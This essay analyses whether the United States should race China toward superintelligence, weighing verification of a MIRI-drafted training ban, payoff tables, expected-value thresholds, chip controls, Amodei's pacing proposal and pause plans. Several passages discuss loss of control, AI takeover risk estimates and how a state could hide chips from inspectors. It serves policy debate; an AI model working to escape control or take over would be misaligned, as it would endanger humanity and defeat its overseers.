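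Katzke and Futerman argue that governments could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, which would make an agreement practical. They are largely right about size, because a project with hundreds of thousands of chips, unlike a hospital's scheduling system, needs huge buildings and as much electricity as a city.

The purpose of a large project is much harder to see. Commercial developers already use the largest data centres, and the same chips can run a model that writes software for customers and later train its more powerful successor. OpenAI and Alibaba both say they want to go beyond human ability, so their civilian AI is also their route to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman's claim holds if the agreement bans all training above a certain size, whatever its purpose, but not if companies may keep building bigger commercial models and have to promise only that none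 will be superintelligent.

### A draft agreement and its weak points

In November 2025, MIRI published a detailed proposal for such a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and further training of an existing model using more than 10^23. Developers would have to declare runs above 10^22 and let inspectors monitor them. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the ban would cover new models trained with far less computation. People could keep using existing AI that was safe.

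Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. One can check that number with a simple formula:

Operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of time in useful work × seconds

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If each does useful work half the time, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring starts, and four years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. A hobbyist or small laboratory could stay below the threshold without being able to do much harm.

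Under the same assumptions, a government that hid about 6,300 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in a year, a hundred times the limit. The chips would use around 10 megawatts, as much as 8,000 American homes, and a factory complex could conceal that demand. At roughly $40,000 a chip, the $2.5 billion at stake in the Supermicro smuggling case would pay for ten times as many chips as a hidden project of this size would need.

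A single hidden training run wouldn't necessarily produce superintelligence. Developers use a lot of computing power on experiments before they know what to train, and a secret team would have fewer people to help and no customers to find its mistakes. It would also have to keep engineers, suppliers and electricity companies quiet for years. The draft combines chip counts with spying and protection for whistleblowers, so it relies partly on such people. An agreement could therefore miss some chips and still have a good chance of exposing a large project.

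Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they reduce the size of the project that inspectors have to find. If software becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about five years. It could then be trained without breaking the limit. If a ban on research halved the pace of improvement, the same reduction would take about ten years.

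The draft therefore bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Governments could close laboratories and stop them from publishing, but a few researchers with laptops could still develop new ideas with help from existing AI. Inspectors would have to interview scientists and examine how organisations used the models they already had. Many countries would find these inspections intrusive, and a government could misuse them to spy on or silence its own researchers. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it in 2025. They acknowledged that new methods could weaken it and that the political will to adopt it did not yet exist.

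Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could make arms control agreements easier to monitor, for example by comparing satellite images with records of electricity use and chip sales. But the US and Chinese governments would both have to trust the AI's conclusions, and either could use similar systems to fake convincing records.

How much cheating an agreement could tolerate depends on what a small lead would let a country do. If a six-month lead would let it disarm its rival, even one hidden data centre could be intolerable, and neither side would accept much uncertainty. If the lead would bring only somewhat better AI, inspectors could safely miss a small project as long as they found it before it grew. The people who most fear a Chinese superintelligence therefore need the strictest inspections, while those who doubt that a lead would be decisive could accept a looser agreement sooner.

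## When is racing the better choice under uncertainty?

Racing makes sense for a government that expects a lead to become decisive, as long as racing adds little danger and no safer policy would keep the country ahead. Nobody knows whether a lead would become decisive, and the other two conditions look doubtful for the United States today.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. People who expect a race that nobody wants often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind instead. There, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off than if neither had.

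They illustrate this with payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0. Their table makes sense only if the first number in each pair belongs to the player who chooses the column, which gives one country these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

A country that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too, because that gives it 10 rather than 2. If it expects its rival to race, it will race, because that gives it 1 rather than 0. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, because racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

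The payoff for racing alone depends on how much a government wants to dominate others and how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose racing alone brings either dominance, worth 12, or disaster, worth 0, while not racing is worth 10. The country then has a reason to race if it puts the chance of disaster below about 17%. If it values dominance at 20, that threshold rises to 50%. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, which keeps the value of dominance low. A government that hoped to end its rival's political system might value dominance much more.

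Doubting superintelligence doesn't necessarily make restraint easier. If AI is profitable and fairly safe, each country gains by developing it faster, whatever the other does. Both may even be better off racing than holding back, in which case there is no dilemma to solve.

In a trust dilemma, a country's better choice depends on how likely its rival is to hold back. If that probability is p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise could change the payoffs when a country's survival is at stake, but they conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could support an agreement.

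That conclusion depends on the payoff for being left behind (0), which is only slightly worse than the payoff for a race between both countries (1). If being left behind were worth −20, a country would have to be 72% sure that its rival would hold back before it held back too. A country that believes superintelligence will be decisive therefore needs more trust in its rival, because being left behind would be worse.

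Katzke and Futerman also describe how a government could knowingly accept a risk of human extinction. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten humanity's survival. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. Because the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it chooses the smaller risk and goes ahead.

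The answer changes if extinction is worse than Chinese dominance. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and Chinese dominance would be 40% as bad as extinction. Waiting would then be as bad as a 9.2% chance of extinction, slightly better than building. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese system from 20% to 5% would make waiting better even for a government that considered extinction and Chinese dominance equally bad. The physicist Arthur Compton took the extreme position when discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

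### How likely must the compounding case be?

A government can't know whether gains from AI will compound or level off, but it can work out how likely compounding would have to be for racing to be the better choice. The following calculation uses invented numbers.

In the compounding case, racing adds 20 percentage points to the chance of an American victory worth 100, a gain of 20. It also adds 10 points to the chance of a catastrophe, such as a major war or loss of control, with a harm of 150. That is a loss of 15, so the net gain from racing is 5. In the levelling-off case, the extra lead is worth only 2, while the harm from accidents, tension and wasted money is 5, so racing has a net loss of 3.

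If the compounding case has probability p, racing pays when 5p is greater than 3(1 − p). That means p has to be above 37.5%. The threshold is very sensitive to the added danger:

| Extra chance of catastrophe | Net result if AI compounds | Racing pays if compounding is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | +12.5 | 19% |
| 10 points | +5 | 37.5% |
| 12 points | +2 | 60% |
| 15 points | −2.5 | Never |

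At 15 points, racing is the worse choice in both cases, so someone could be certain that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world and still have no reason to race. Belief in decisive advantage is necessary for this argument, because racing is the worse choice without it, but it isn't sufficient.

Even if a lead compounds, victory may not be worth 100, since a country with far better AI would still have to overcome its rival's nuclear deterrent. If it had a 50% chance of doing so, and its lead would otherwise be worth 10, victory would be worth 55 on average. If racing also raised the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, it would then lose 4 in the compounding case.

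An advocate of racing can reply that a Chinese victory would bring its own catastrophes. Amodei, quoted by Bauschard, predicts that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will run risks that American companies are carefully preventing. Suppose the United States has a 70% chance of winning without racing and 90% with it. If it wins, its AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 20% if it raced. If China wins, the chance is 30%. Racing then doubles the danger from American AI but raises the total chance of catastrophe by only 5 points, from 16% to 21%, which puts this case in the first row of the table.

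Racing also looks better when the country is about to lose. If racing added 60 percentage points to the chance of victory instead of 20, it would be the better choice even if the chance of compounding were only 7%. But the United States is months ahead in models and further ahead in compute, so it has less to gain. If an American race also made China speed up, the gain might fall to 12 points, and racing would have a net loss of 3 in the compounding case.

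The most contentious number is the 150 assigned to the harm of a catastrophe, which makes it only one and a half times as bad as victory is good. Someone who thinks human extinction would be ten times as bad as victory is good should refuse to race if racing adds more than 2 percentage points of extinction risk.

Real estimates of the danger are personal judgements, but some are very high. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and 75% with hardly any effort to prevent one. Political will and spending on safety explain part of that gap. But if racing accounted for just a fifth of the gap, it would raise the risk by 13.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 13.3 points above which racing becomes the worse choice in the example.

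Racing also has to be better than the alternatives. Suppose export controls and better security would add 12 points to the chance of victory and 2 to the chance of catastrophe. In the compounding case, they would gain 9, compared with 5 for racing. If they also gained 1 in the levelling-off case, they would be better than racing no matter how likely compounding was.

### Holding a lead without racing

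In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) writes that people who expect something like another industrial revolution will naturally want to share AI with all of humanity, while people who expect AI to be able to destroy the world within three years will naturally ask why anyone is building it at full speed. Neither expectation alone is a reason to race. Either group may still want a lead if it fears what a rival might do with AI, but a country can try to keep one without telling its own developers to hurry.

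Anthropic says America's task is "largely to avoid squandering our advantage", mainly by refusing to help China catch up. Feith (2026) told the Senate that compute was likely to be the decisive factor, but accepted that China has excellent engineers and enormous energy resources. More compute is useful whether AI progress compounds or levels off.

Better security would also preserve the lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that three Chinese companies allegedly generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Blocking such accounts doesn't require training a more dangerous model.

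A lead may also help with diplomacy. Bessent said in May that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). That explanation suits an American official, but it makes sense that a country would be keener on limits when it is behind. A lead that seemed likely to become permanent could instead frighten China into sabotage or a crash programme.

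Controls can also go too far if they push other countries towards Chinese AI. Lawfare points out that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's open-weight model, Qwen. Barring foreign nationals from the best American models would hurt American laboratories too, because more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad.

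These costs matter most if AI levels off, because customers and skilled workers will then be worth more than a few months' lead. Limiting China's access to advanced chips and protecting against theft are therefore better policies than a broad ban on foreigners using American AI, whether or not AI levels off.

### Slowing by no more than the lead

Amodei once told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that slowing down unilaterally would let China jump ahead. By September 2026 he wanted American companies to slow down, though by no more than their lead over Chinese projects.

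Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

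In November Amodei turned these ideas into principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

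His speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will experiment on its own with a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks that waiting 14 days per generation of Claude is absurdly little. He assumes that six more generations would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six such waits would delay that point by only 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop.

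By the same arithmetic, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is longer than the American lead. But researchers can keep working with older models while they wait, so the true delay would be shorter. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI and recommends policies for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates from the group's model:

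| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If they are roughly right, the longer wait would use up most of a six-month lead. The 14-day wait would slow the United States only slightly, but it would also add little time for safety research.

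The lead might shrink by less than the delay if Chinese developers depend on American models. *America First*, a newsletter article, suggests that slower American releases could then slow foreign laboratories too. It calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's progress comes from public American models. A waiting period could also have the opposite effect if an American company sold its new model during the wait, because Chinese developers could then use it for research before the company's own researchers could. To prevent this, the rule would have to delay release as well or include strong protection against such use.

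Supporters of racing think even this much caution is a mistake. Leavy calls slowing down "painful self-sabotage". He argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. People have downloaded Qwen three billion times in six months, so his concern about open-weight models is reasonable. But a waiting period for the most advanced models would not stop American companies from publishing weaker ones.

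Amodei's other critics doubt that a few months would be enough. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence very safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead alone would allow. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, including three chip bills that Amodei supports. But he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

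Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race. A rule that slowed every company equally could protect its lead. Amodei's call for legislation addresses part of this objection, as long as the government writes rules that the companies can't quietly weaken.

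Some people would build a lead now and use it later for safety research. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) prefers a global pause but defends a fallback in case nobody can arrange one. Under this plan, the most safety-conscious companies would stay ahead, stop just short of superintelligence, and "burn the lead" by using their most advanced AI for safety research. They would release a superintelligence at the last moment before a less careful rival overtook them.

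Vitalik says that this amounts to racing, since the careful companies would first have to build dangerous AI as fast as they could. That is true if they gain the lead through speed, but less true if the lead comes from chip controls. In either case, the plan works only if the leader is willing to stop when its AI is most valuable and knows how far behind the others are.

### Pausing first

Lifland would reverse Amodei's priorities. He would have the United States pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a shared slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead, while the government tried to slow China down.

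The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how its preferred outcome, "Plan A", might work. In the scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029 to make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan is a recommendation rather than a forecast. The project doesn't want to rely on the winner of a race using its lead to slow down, because it doesn't expect the winner to have much of a lead or to slow down voluntarily.

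Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that China might agree to an enforced tie because it fears losing the race. The two governments would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, stopping in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the most brilliant people. They would spend years using that AI to work on safety.

Waiting too long is also dangerous. Arms agreements often break down, as the New START treaty on nuclear weapons did when it expired in 2026 after Russia and the United States had fallen out over Ukraine. A country could also use hidden chips for a secret project. Plan A estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. If these estimates are too optimistic, the agreement would have less time to achieve its purpose.

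If China ignored a pause, the American lead would shrink each month, and the United States would lose some bargaining power with it. A limited pause would reduce that loss. In another invented example, a three-month pause loses 5 points if China ignores it and gains 30 if it leads to a deal. The pause is worth trying if the chance of a deal is above one in seven.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes something similar for a single company. The company would stop trying to make its AI more capable, move staff to safety research and products, and resume training if its rivals didn't follow. It would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what others were doing, as Irving admits, and so would a government.

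If AI levels off, a long pause would delay medicines and economic growth while preventing few catastrophes. Astral Codex Ten concedes that Plan A hardly matters if AI leads only to modest innovations in the 2040s. Under uncertainty, a short pause would be much easier to justify than a commitment to wait until 2040, because the two countries could extend it as they learned more.

### Choosing before anyone knows

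A government can divide its money and effort among several options. Repairing software, preparing hospitals for attacks and teaching people to use AI would help whether or not AI compounded. If it did, these measures probably wouldn't stop a hostile superintelligence, but they could limit the damage from the weaker systems that came before it.

That makes defence, adoption, chip controls and better security a sensible starting point. The United States can add waiting periods while its lead lasts, and offer to pause for longer if China does the same. A country that mistakenly pauses or sets too strict a chip rule loses months but can change course, which it can't do after a nuclear war or after losing control of a superintelligence.

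Signs of compounding can be a reason to race or a reason to slow down. Suppose a government gives the compounding case a 25% probability, then sees a speedup in AI research that is three times as likely in that case as otherwise. Its estimate should rise to 50%, above the 37.5% threshold in the earlier example. But if faster progress also leaves developers less time for testing, racing might add 15 points of catastrophe risk instead of 10. Racing would then be the worse choice however likely compounding was, and the same evidence would be a reason to slow down.

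The case for racing would become much stronger if China were close to winning and unwilling to accept limits, chip controls were failing, and American developers had convincing evidence that they could control more capable AI. If the other conditions held without that evidence, a country could be tempted to race when it was least able to do so safely.

| Option | If AI compounds | If AI levels off | What should make a government favour it more |
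|---|---|---|---|
| All-out racing | Pays only if it adds little danger and a lead can overcome nuclear deterrence | Loses | China is about to win, controls and talks have failed, and tests show that developers can control stronger AI |
| Chip controls and better security | Hold up | Hold up if they don't drive away too many customers and researchers | Chip shortages or blocked copying clearly slow Chinese developers |
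| Slowing by no more than the lead | Holds up, but may buy too little time | Holds up at a modest cost | The lead is several months long and safety research is falling behind |
| Pausing first, then negotiating | Could be best if China follows, but costly if it doesn't | A short pause costs little, but a long one delays useful AI | China pauses too or accepts inspections, or developers can't correct dangerous behaviour |
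| Adoption and defence | Help, but aren't enough | Hold up best | New models improve less each time and followers catch up quickly |
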